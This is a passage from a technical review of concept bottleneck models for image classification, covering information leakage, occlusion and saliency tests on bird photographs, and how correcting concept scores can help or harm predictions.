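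The CBM's smaller gap is harder to interpret. Saralajew and colleagues first describe it as a sign of dependence on "non-concept pathways", but a strict CBM has no such pathways. They then suggest, more plausibly, that the gap arises because the CBM's label predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards on fixed scores. The two may therefore differ in accuracy even though they use the same information. They had no counterpart to the embedding probe to check this.

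The same difference in training could account for part of the embedding model's gap. Comparing its two probes avoids this problem because both were trained after the model. They still differ by 5.3 points with species labels and 16.3 points with per-image labels.

A gap measures the accuracy that the probe could not get from the scores. It doesn't measure how much the model relies on its scores for the rest of its accuracy. Measuring that reliance requires cutting off the side path, as Debot and Marra did.

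Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before training the probe lowered the probe's accuracy for the embedding model by 13.5 points with per-image labels but only 0.1 with species labels. This is expected because the species labels already encode each species in zeros and ones. The embedding model's rounded scores differed from the nearest species' labels in only 3.9 of the 112 concepts on average.

### Limiting the model to small patches

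Class information can also enter the scores themselves. To find its source, Saralajew and colleagues varied the design of a simple model that scores each concept at every position in the image and keeps the highest score. A probe then predicts the species from these highest scores alone, so its accuracy measures how much class information they contain.

They varied how much of the image each position's features could depend on. These features can depend on most or all of the image in ResNet50, a standard image network, but only on a small square patch in a BagNet. All the models in the table learned from species labels.

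| Visible patch | Training | Concept accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The last row shows the effect of joint training. With the same patch size, adding the species to the training objective raised the probe's accuracy at identifying species from the scores by about 12 points and lowered concept accuracy by about 20 points.

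The effect of patch size is less clear. The researchers conclude that most of the class information in the ResNet50 scores comes from outside a local patch. But a small patch makes it harder to recognize shapes and patterns, so some of the lost information was about the concepts. Because the species labels identify the species, any loss of concept accuracy can lower the probe's accuracy.

The researchers also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% that per-image labels support, and they take this as a sign that the small-patch scores carry about as much class information as the recorded attributes. But the two may carry different information. When the small-patch model was trained on per-image labels, the probe reached only 25.2%.

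Two other design choices were harder to assess. One was whether concepts share features. Giving each concept its own features improved both concept and probe accuracy, so the researchers consider separate features necessary for usable scores in this design.

The other was how the score combines its parts. An ordinary concept score is

wᵢ · g(x) = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos θᵢ,

where g(x) is the list of image features, wᵢ is the concept's list of weights, and θᵢ is the angle between them. A large ‖g(x)‖ can push many scores to extreme values at once, whether or not the features match each concept. In a separate experiment on a standard CBM, setting both lengths to 1 barely changed concept accuracy (82.8% to 81.6%) but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. The researchers infer that the length carries class information. However, the change also makes it difficult for one shared list of features to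 match several different concepts, and the main experiment did not vary the scoring rule.

Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of design choices, and replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet changes more than the patch size. They therefore present the results as evidence of where class information enters, not as an exact breakdown of a model's accuracy.

### The head as a stand-in for other parts

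Each score in the small-patch model comes from a single patch, so the researchers could locate its evidence without a saliency method. For each concept that the model correctly detected, they checked whether the patch's center was within about 34 pixels of the correct body part in a 224 × 224 image.

| Body part | Species labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
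| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, the patches for body, wing and tail concepts were mostly on the head. The head is especially useful for distinguishing species, and the species determines every label, so a score for "white belly" can be accurate even if it comes from a patch that shows no belly. Limiting a model to small patches ensures that the evidence is local, but not that it comes from the body part the concept describes.

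Per-image labels reduced this bias but did not remove it. In a stricter test, the researchers compared concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as a black wing and a black tail, and checked whether a score's patch was closer to its own part than to the other. With species labels, the patch was closer to its own part 51.9% of the time, and with per-image labels 56.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

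The test covers only correct detections of visible parts, not false detections. Even when the patch is in the right place, the score may not measure its concept. For example, a score for "hooked bill" could come from a patch on the head but respond to the color around the eye. The test did not include ordinary CBMs and concept embedding models because their features don't depend on separate patches.

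### Hiding the relevant part

Researchers can test any model's concept scores by hiding a body part in the image. For each concept present in an image, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part it refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, they also blurred random areas and unrelated parts. All the models were trained on species labels.

| Model | Range of scores | Fall when relevant part is hidden | Excess over random area | Excess over unrelated part |
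|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-patch model | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 |
| Concept embedding model | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 |

The embedding model's concept scores barely changed, which agrees with Raman and colleagues' result for the same kind of model. Yet hiding the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of the image–concept pairs. In those pairs, comparing the concept scores before and after would reveal almost nothing to explain the new prediction.

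Saralajew and colleagues do not report how often blurring a random area or an unrelated part changed the species. The 19.4% therefore shows that predictions can change while the concept score stays almost the same, but not that the named part was responsible. The scores may also hide some of the change, because a probability near 1 can stay there even if the evidence for it weakens considerably. For instance, if the raw score falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982.

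The two models also used different networks and cropped the photographs differently, so the results are comparable only within each row. In the small-patch model, hiding the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while hiding another part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.135. This fits the finding that the scores for other parts' concepts often depend on the head.

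In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models that learn without human concept labels. When they blacked out the image region for each concept, the concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their original value, according to Saralajew and colleagues' summary.

If hiding a part does not lower a concept's score, the model may still use that part when it is visible. A model can have several sources of evidence for a concept and rely on the others when one is missing. Training on CUB rewards this, because the labels give a tail color even for photographs where something covers the tail. If the score does fall, it depends on the hidden area, but it may respond to something there other than the named concept.

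### Labels that lead to the right evidence

CBMs sometimes use the right part of the image. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained CBMs on pictures of three playing cards, with one concept for each of the 52 cards. The concept labels were accurate for every picture, and the cards appeared in many combinations. For most concepts, a saliency method gave the right card 70% to 80% of the positive relevance it assigned to the three cards. An even split would give 33%.

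The researchers then gave each type of poker hand a fixed set of three cards, much as each CUB species has a fixed set of attributes. Average concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most concept scores no longer depended mainly on the right card. For example, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so nothing in training required the model to distinguish them. The four of clubs and the four of spades appeared in more than one kind of hand, and the model located them correctly. Appearing in more than one kind of hand was not always enough, since the score for the five of diamonds, which appeared in three, still responded to the five of clubs.

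Results on chest x-rays were weaker. When each image had its own labels, the model used different areas for different concepts, often within the regions that radiologists had marked. But even for the best concepts, less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside those regions. When Furby and colleagues kept only x-rays with one fixed set of concepts, the model used similar areas for every concept.

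These experiments relied on saliency maps, so Margeloiu and colleagues' doubts apply to them too. But the same saliency method gave very different results when only the card combinations and their labels changed, which suggests that the data caused the difference. Furby and colleagues conclude that a CBM needs both accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts. Per-image labels on CUB meet these conditions only partly, since one worker's judgments contain mistakes and the real attributes of a species still tend to occur together. That may be why using per-image labels moved some of the evidence from the head to the body but left the evidence for most tail and leg concepts in the wrong place.

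## Does correcting a concept improve the answer, and is leakage always a defect?

Hiding part of an image tests what the concept scores depend on, while a concept intervention tests how the label depends on those scores. Researchers usually plot the results as an intervention curve, which shows a model's accuracy or error against the number of corrected concepts. If the label predictor uses the concepts as their names suggest, accuracy should rise with each correction.

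### Reading an intervention curve

Koh and colleagues drew such curves for knee x-rays in 2020. They replaced the concept scores with the radiologists' values one at a time, always in the same order, and recomputed the arthritis grade after each step. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

The effect of corrections depended on the training method. The independent model began with a slightly larger error than the sequential and joint models (0.435 versus 0.418) but had the smallest error once all ten values were correct, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what an intervention supplies. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with a very small λ. Its scores did not match the concepts they were named after closely, so the true values were the wrong input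 for its label predictor. Corrections were also less effective when the label predictor was linear instead of a small neural network, which Koh and colleagues could not explain.

On CUB, some of the label predictors received raw scores, which have no fixed value for "present". To correct a concept, the researchers set its score near the top of its usual range for "present" or near the bottom for "absent". Corrections worked better in a joint model whose label predictor received probabilities, although its error before any correction was higher (22.4% versus 19.9%).

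These curves assume an expert who never makes a mistake. On CUB they are also biased, because each correction reveals part of the species' shared profile, whether or not the photograph supports it. Koh and colleagues did, however, limit corrections to visible body parts. The x-ray results are better evidence, since patients with the same grade can have different concept values.

Even an unbiased curve measures only how the label responds to corrections, and a model's label can respond well when most of its predictions don't depend on the concepts. Suppose a room classifier has a side path that correctly classifies 80 of every 100 photographs, whatever the concept scores are. The scores decide the other 20, and half of those predictions are wrong. Correcting the concepts raises accuracy from 90% to 100%. A strict bottleneck that made the same ten mistakes could have an identical curve, but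 in the first model the concepts had no influence on 80 of the 100 predictions.

Koh and colleagues warned that a side path prevents clean intervention on a single concept, because the path may carry the model's own estimate of that concept. If a user sets "bed" to 0, the unlabeled neurons may still contain evidence of a bed.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections should be especially useful when the input differs from the training data. For example, an expert may still be able to read a noisy x-ray that confuses the model. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) tested this by changing up to 10% of the color values in each image to their minimum or maximum. The table shows species accuracy on CUB with the usual 112 concepts.

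| Model | Clean images, no corrections | Clean images, all corrected | Noisy images, no corrections | Noisy images, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

In a strict bottleneck, correcting a concept replaces its score with a fixed value. Once every concept has been corrected, the label predictor receives the same input for a clean photograph and a noisy one. Replacing the scores also removes any information that had leaked into them.

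Correcting the concepts doesn't change a residual computed from the image, so any damage from noise remains. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. With all concepts corrected, the post-hoc model with a residual scored about 5 percentage points higher than the one without it on clean images, and about 34 lower on noisy ones. The results varied considerably between training runs, but by much less than the loss on noisy images. Concept embedding models have the same weakness. Correcting "bed" selects the embedding for its presence or its absence, but the network has computed both from the noisy image.

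Erasing the leaked information during a correction deprives a model with an incomplete concept set of information it needs, but leaving it in place may cause the label predictor to make errors on unfamiliar images.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues try to resolve the conflict with a model called MixCEM, which represents each concept's presence and absence by

fixed embedding + (1 − H(p)) × residual embedding.

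The fixed embedding is the same for every image, while the residual depends on the image. The model keeps less of the residual as H(p), the uncertainty in bits of the concept's predicted probability p, increases. A prediction of 0.99 keeps 92% of the residual, one of 0.9 keeps 53%, and one of 0.5 removes it. Noise tends to make concept predictions less certain, so the model relies less on the residual when the residual is more likely to be misleading. Training also rewards the model for predicting the label from the fixed embeddings and the true concepts alone.

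The researchers compared the results with an ideal classifier that uses only the corrected concepts. A model with a side path should do at least as well after the same corrections. On noisy images, MixCEM was the only model with a side path that usually met this standard. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and part of the curve for CelebA, where the concept labels are unreliable. On animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than a concept embedding model's.

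MixCEM did not always recover the accuracy it had on clean images. Its safeguard also depends on the encoder being uncertain, so if the encoder makes a confident but wrong prediction on an unfamiliar image, MixCEM keeps the residual. And if the image is too poor for an expert to recognize the concept, the expert cannot correct it.

A bottleneck can also help before anyone corrects a concept. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for a joint CBM. Different species share concepts such as "black wings", so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the backgrounds less useful for predicting concepts than for predicting species.

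### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it. The argument starts from incomplete concept sets, which are hard to avoid because nobody can list in advance every concept that future tasks will need. Generating concepts automatically has not solved the problem, since models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

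With such a set, a model that uses only the true concept values cannot be accurate. The missing information, I(Y;X|C), has to reach the label predictor through leakage or a side path, which Espinosa Zarlenga also counts as leakage. Users generally expect a model to be accurate above all. The paper argues that if researchers insist on removing all leakage, concept-based models will remain impractical for most real tasks.

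The paper also rejects the claim that leakage necessarily makes corrections ineffective. Several models with leakage respond to corrections about as well as independent CBMs do, or better, though others hardly respond when concepts are missing. The paper therefore tries to identify which kind of leakage is harmless.

### Benign leakage

The definition divides each concept's representation into a part that corrections overwrite, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part that they leave alone, Rᵢ. In a hybrid CBM, the first part is the concept's score and the unlabeled neurons are a residual shared by all concepts. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

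1. Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).
2. Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where −i means every concept except i.

Sufficiency means that the residual supplies all the relevant information the concepts lack. Localization means that the part people can correct gives the label predictor as much information about the label as the true concept would.

Suppose a model estimates from photographs how much hotel rooms cost above the basic rate. A double bed adds $10 and a sea view adds $100. Half the rooms have each feature, independently of the other, and "double bed" is the only listed concept. Knowing whether a room has a double bed leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its price, because the room may or may not have a sea view.

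If the residual records the sea view, it is sufficient because it supplies that bit. The bed score supplies the other bit, as the true concept would, so localization also holds. If the residual instead records the price itself, it is still sufficient, but localization fails because the bed score adds 0 bits where the true concept would add 1.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. It is the label error that remains after every concept has its true value:

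L_int = average of L(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the model's representation of the image after all corrections, f is the label predictor, and L is the error for one example. In a strict CBM that represents each concept by a single score, training f on this term alone is the same as independent training. In a model with a side path, the term also trains the residual.

The paper proves that minimizing this term maximizes sufficiency:

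1. After all corrections, the label predictor receives the true concepts C and the residual R.
2. If the label predictor is flexible enough, its lowest possible log loss is H(Y|C,R), the uncertainty about the label that remains.
3. This equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). The first part depends only on the data, so the loss is lowest when I(Y;R|C) is highest, and its upper limit is I(Y;X|C).

Localization has no corresponding proof. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the label predictor reads each concept from the place where corrections appear, the residual has to supply only what is missing. A network that ignored those places would have to encode the concepts again somewhere else.

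One test of this hypothesis used an ordinary network that learned bird species with no training penalty for wrong concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 of its neurons to one concept each and added the new term, which is calculated with those neurons overwritten by the true concept values. Correcting the neurons, as a person would, then raised the network's accuracy, and the neurons came to resemble their concepts. In about 81% of comparisons, a neuron's value was higher for an image with its concept than for an image without it, where guessing would give 50%.

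This supports the hypothesis but makes intervention curves weaker evidence about explanations. The 22 neurons did not form a bottleneck, so the network could still use all its other neurons. A model can therefore learn to respond to corrections without basing most of its ordinary predictions on the concepts.

The term had similar effects on other designs. With only 22 concepts, large hybrid CBMs, joint CBMs with raw scores, and concept embedding models trained without random corrections barely responded to interventions until they were trained with the new term. With the full set of 112 concepts, they responded even without it, though less than independent CBMs did.

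### The comparison on 22 concepts

The main evidence that leakage can be compatible with interpretability comes from the hybrid CBM with 22 concepts and 500 unlabeled neurons. Espinosa Zarlenga trained it with the new term and compared it with an independent CBM, which the paper treats as leakage-free.

| Measure | Hybrid CBM | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (50% is guessing) | 93.7% | 93.9% |
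| Top-five weights shared with an independent CBM | 4.31 | 4.45 (two runs) |

The last row compares the linear label predictors. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five largest weights in each model and counted how many belonged to the same concepts. On average, the hybrid CBM shared 4.31 of the five with the independent CBM, almost as many as two independent CBMs shared with each other. Without the new term, the hybrid CBM shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga infers that the hybrid CBM uses concepts much as the independent one does, and asks why people should call only one of them interpretable.

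The overlap is informative about the concepts because nearly all of the hybrid model's largest weights, out of 522 per species, belonged to the same few concepts as in the independent model. Comparing more than five weights gave similar results.

However, the overlap does not measure the combined effect of the 500 unlabeled neurons. Suppose a species' five largest weights are all 1 and belong to concepts present in the photograph, while its weights on the unlabeled neurons are all 0.05. If those neurons have an average activation of 0.5, the five concepts contribute 5 points to the species and the unlabeled neurons contribute 500 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 12.5. The overlap could be five out of five even though most of the total came from unlabeled neurons.

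The accuracy figures suggest that the side path has a large effect. If cutting it off left the hybrid model no more accurate than the independent CBM, at least 26% of its predictions would have to change, including more than a third of its correct ones. The model might keep more of its accuracy if its concept scores also contained leaked information about the species, but then the scores would not represent only the concepts they are named after. Espinosa Zarlenga did not measure how many predictions change without the side path, which the Sidechannel Independence Score is designed to capture.

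The hybrid model's intervention curve supports the same conclusion. After several corrections, the model was more accurate than the independent CBM was with all 22 concepts correct. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that the model still benefits from leakage after corrections. If so, the corrected concepts do not account for all of its answers.

### How a correct correction can make the answer worse

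The definition of benign leakage does not guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledged this, noting that the effect of a correction also depends on the label predictor. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, showed how badly corrections can go wrong.

They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

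η(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction.

A positive value means the corrections made the predictions worse. Their theorem states that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

In the hotel example, this construction has an encoder that, for a small share p of photographs, misjudges whether there is a double bed. The residual, which previously recorded the sea view directly, is now 1 if the bed score and the sea view differ and 0 if they are the same. The label predictor can still work out the sea view correctly for every photograph by comparing the residual with the bed score.

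For example, a room with a sea view and no double bed costs $100 extra. The encoder wrongly gives it a bed score of 1. This matches the sea-view value, which is also 1, so the residual is 0.

| | Bed score | Residual | Inferred sea view | Estimate | True price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1 | 0 | Yes | $110 | $100 |
| After correction | 0 | 0 | No | $0 | $100 |

The user has correctly removed the double bed. But the residual was meaningful only together with the encoder's mistake, so the label predictor now responds as if there were no sea view. The error grows from $10 to $100.

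Both conditions for benign leakage hold here, one of them approximately. Given the residual, the bed score supplies 1 bit about the price, exactly as much as the true concept does on its own. Given the true concept, the residual reveals the sea view except when the encoder was wrong. If p is 1%, the residual supplies 0.92 of the missing 1 bit, and the gap shrinks towards zero as p does.

In general, let the unlisted feature be worth b times as much as the listed one. Measured in units of the listed feature's value, the average squared error is p before the correction and b²p after it. The harm is therefore

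η = (b² − 1)p,

which has no upper limit because b can be as large as one likes.

The word "arbitrarily" partly reflects the choice of units. A larger b also spreads the prices further apart, and the harm in this construction is always less than 4p times the variance of the prices. For a user, though, the average over all photographs understates the problem, because a correction changes the estimate only when the encoder was wrong, and in every such case it makes the error b times as large.

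The theorem applies to the two conditions, not to the training term L_int. Ideal training with L_int would not produce this residual, because a residual that recorded the sea view directly would give a lower loss after correction. More generally, correcting all the concepts could not harm a model that fully minimized the term. Its log loss after the corrections would be H(Y|X,C), while a model that has only the image has a loss of at least H(Y|X), which is never smaller than H(Y|X,C). Real training only approximates this minimum, and the argument does not cover correcting only some of the concepts.

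### Correcting only some concepts

People who use a model with hundreds of concepts will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish between harm after correcting every concept and harm after correcting only some.

Correcting only some of a model's concepts can make its answer worse even without leakage. Suppose a room classifier adds 2 × the bed score, subtracts 2 × the sofa score, and outputs "bedroom" if the total is above 1. For an empty room, the encoder wrongly scores both objects 0.8. The errors cancel, so the total is 0 and the model correctly outputs "not a bedroom". If a user corrects only the sofa score to 0, the total rises to 1.6 and the output becomes "bedroom". Correcting the bed score as well brings the total back to 0 and restores the right answer.

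L_int cannot detect this problem because it is evaluated only when every concept is correct. In one example from Espinosa Zarlenga's own results, on animal photographs with 9 of the 85 concepts, strict joint CBMs trained with L_int lost accuracy over the first few corrections.

Verghese and colleagues add a monotonicity penalty, which applies whenever one more correction increases the loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S and i) − ℓ(S)).

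Here ℓ(S) is the loss for an example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. There are too many possible sequences to check, so training samples five steps at a time, from the first correction to the last. The penalty can change the side path and the label predictor but not the concept encoder, because training might otherwise reduce the penalty by making the concept scores less accurate.

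They first tested the two terms on artificial data with 5 listed concepts and 2 to 15 unlisted ones. Without either term, 84% of the possible orders of correction passed through a harmful state. L_int removed the average harm after all corrections but not the partial harm. Adding the penalty reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The penalty alone did less to prevent harm after all corrections.

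On CUB, they made 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained hybrid CBMs on each, and then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

| Measure | L_int only | L_int and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest partial harm | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of concept scores | 0.156 | 0.146 |

Models trained with neither term had an accuracy of 77.9% and a concept error of 0.141. The penalty therefore reduced partial harm with almost no loss of accuracy, but the concept scores were still slightly worse than without the intervention terms. Harm also tended to be greater when the listed concepts explained less of the species, on CUB and in most measures on the artificial data.

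The percentages of harmful orders make the problem look larger than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss ever rises more than 0.00000001 above its starting value. Even the largest rises were small, and some may have come from faulty corrections, since the "true" values were the per-image labels, which still contain a single worker's mistakes.

The benefits of correction were small too. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 in the models trained without either term and lowered it by 0.0019 in those trained with L_int. The models trained with L_int misclassified about 22% of the photographs. For each misclassified photograph, they gave the right species a probability of at most one half, which means a log loss of at least 0.69, so their average loss over all photographs was at least 0.15. Correcting every concept therefore reduced their average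 loss by at most about 1.3%.

In these models, harmless corrections had almost no effect, probably because the side path already supplied most of what the models needed to identify the species. A model that ignored its concept scores would have zero harm and zero monotonicity penalty, so a low value of either does not show that the concepts matter. Corrections had a much stronger effect in Espinosa Zarlenga's CUB experiments, perhaps partly because those experiments used species-level concept labels, which contain more information about the species than per-image labels do.

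Verghese and colleagues also point out that they trained and tested with concepts corrected in random order, while people choose which concepts to correct. A radiologist would probably start with the concepts that look most wrong, and the penalty may work better or worse in that order.

### The dispute over "interpretable"

The two papers agree on more than the theorem might suggest. Both accept that real concept sets are usually incomplete, that an accurate model then needs information from outside the set, and that this information need not make corrections useless. Both also recommend training with L_int. The later paper withdraws the idea that sufficiency and localization are enough to make leakage benign, and it requires corrections to be safe at every step, not only at the end.

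They do not settle whether a model with benign leakage is interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga considers most objections to leakage unfalsifiable because they do not define interpretability, and so uses common proxies for it: the accuracy of the concept scores, the response to corrections, and the weights. By those measures, the hybrid CBM does about as well as the independent CBM or better.

But Debot and Marra do give a testable definition, representation interpretability, which requires a prediction to derive only from units that people can interpret. A hybrid CBM does not meet this definition whenever its unlabeled neurons affect the answer, and neither paper measures how often they do.

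Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, even models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions. Missing concepts can make it impossible to explain the correct label, but a strict bottleneck's prediction can still be fully explained because it depends only on the concepts the model has. Suppose those concepts are "four legs" and "wings", and the model classifies a lizard as not a reptile. The explanation that the animal has four legs and no wings is complete, and it shows why the model is wrong. A model with a side path may classify the lizard correctly, but the deciding evidence could be in an unnamed neuron.

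The practical argument for leakage is stronger. With 22 concepts, the choice was between a model with 73% accuracy whose concepts only partly explained its answers and one with 48% accuracy whose concepts explained them fully. A birdwatcher would probably prefer the more accurate model, but someone who has to justify each decision to the person it affects might not be able to use either.

Partial reasons would be more useful if the model also reported how much of each prediction they explained. With a linear label predictor, the model only has to add up the points from the named concepts and the points from the unlabeled neurons separately for each photograph. Users could then tell which predictions the concepts account for.
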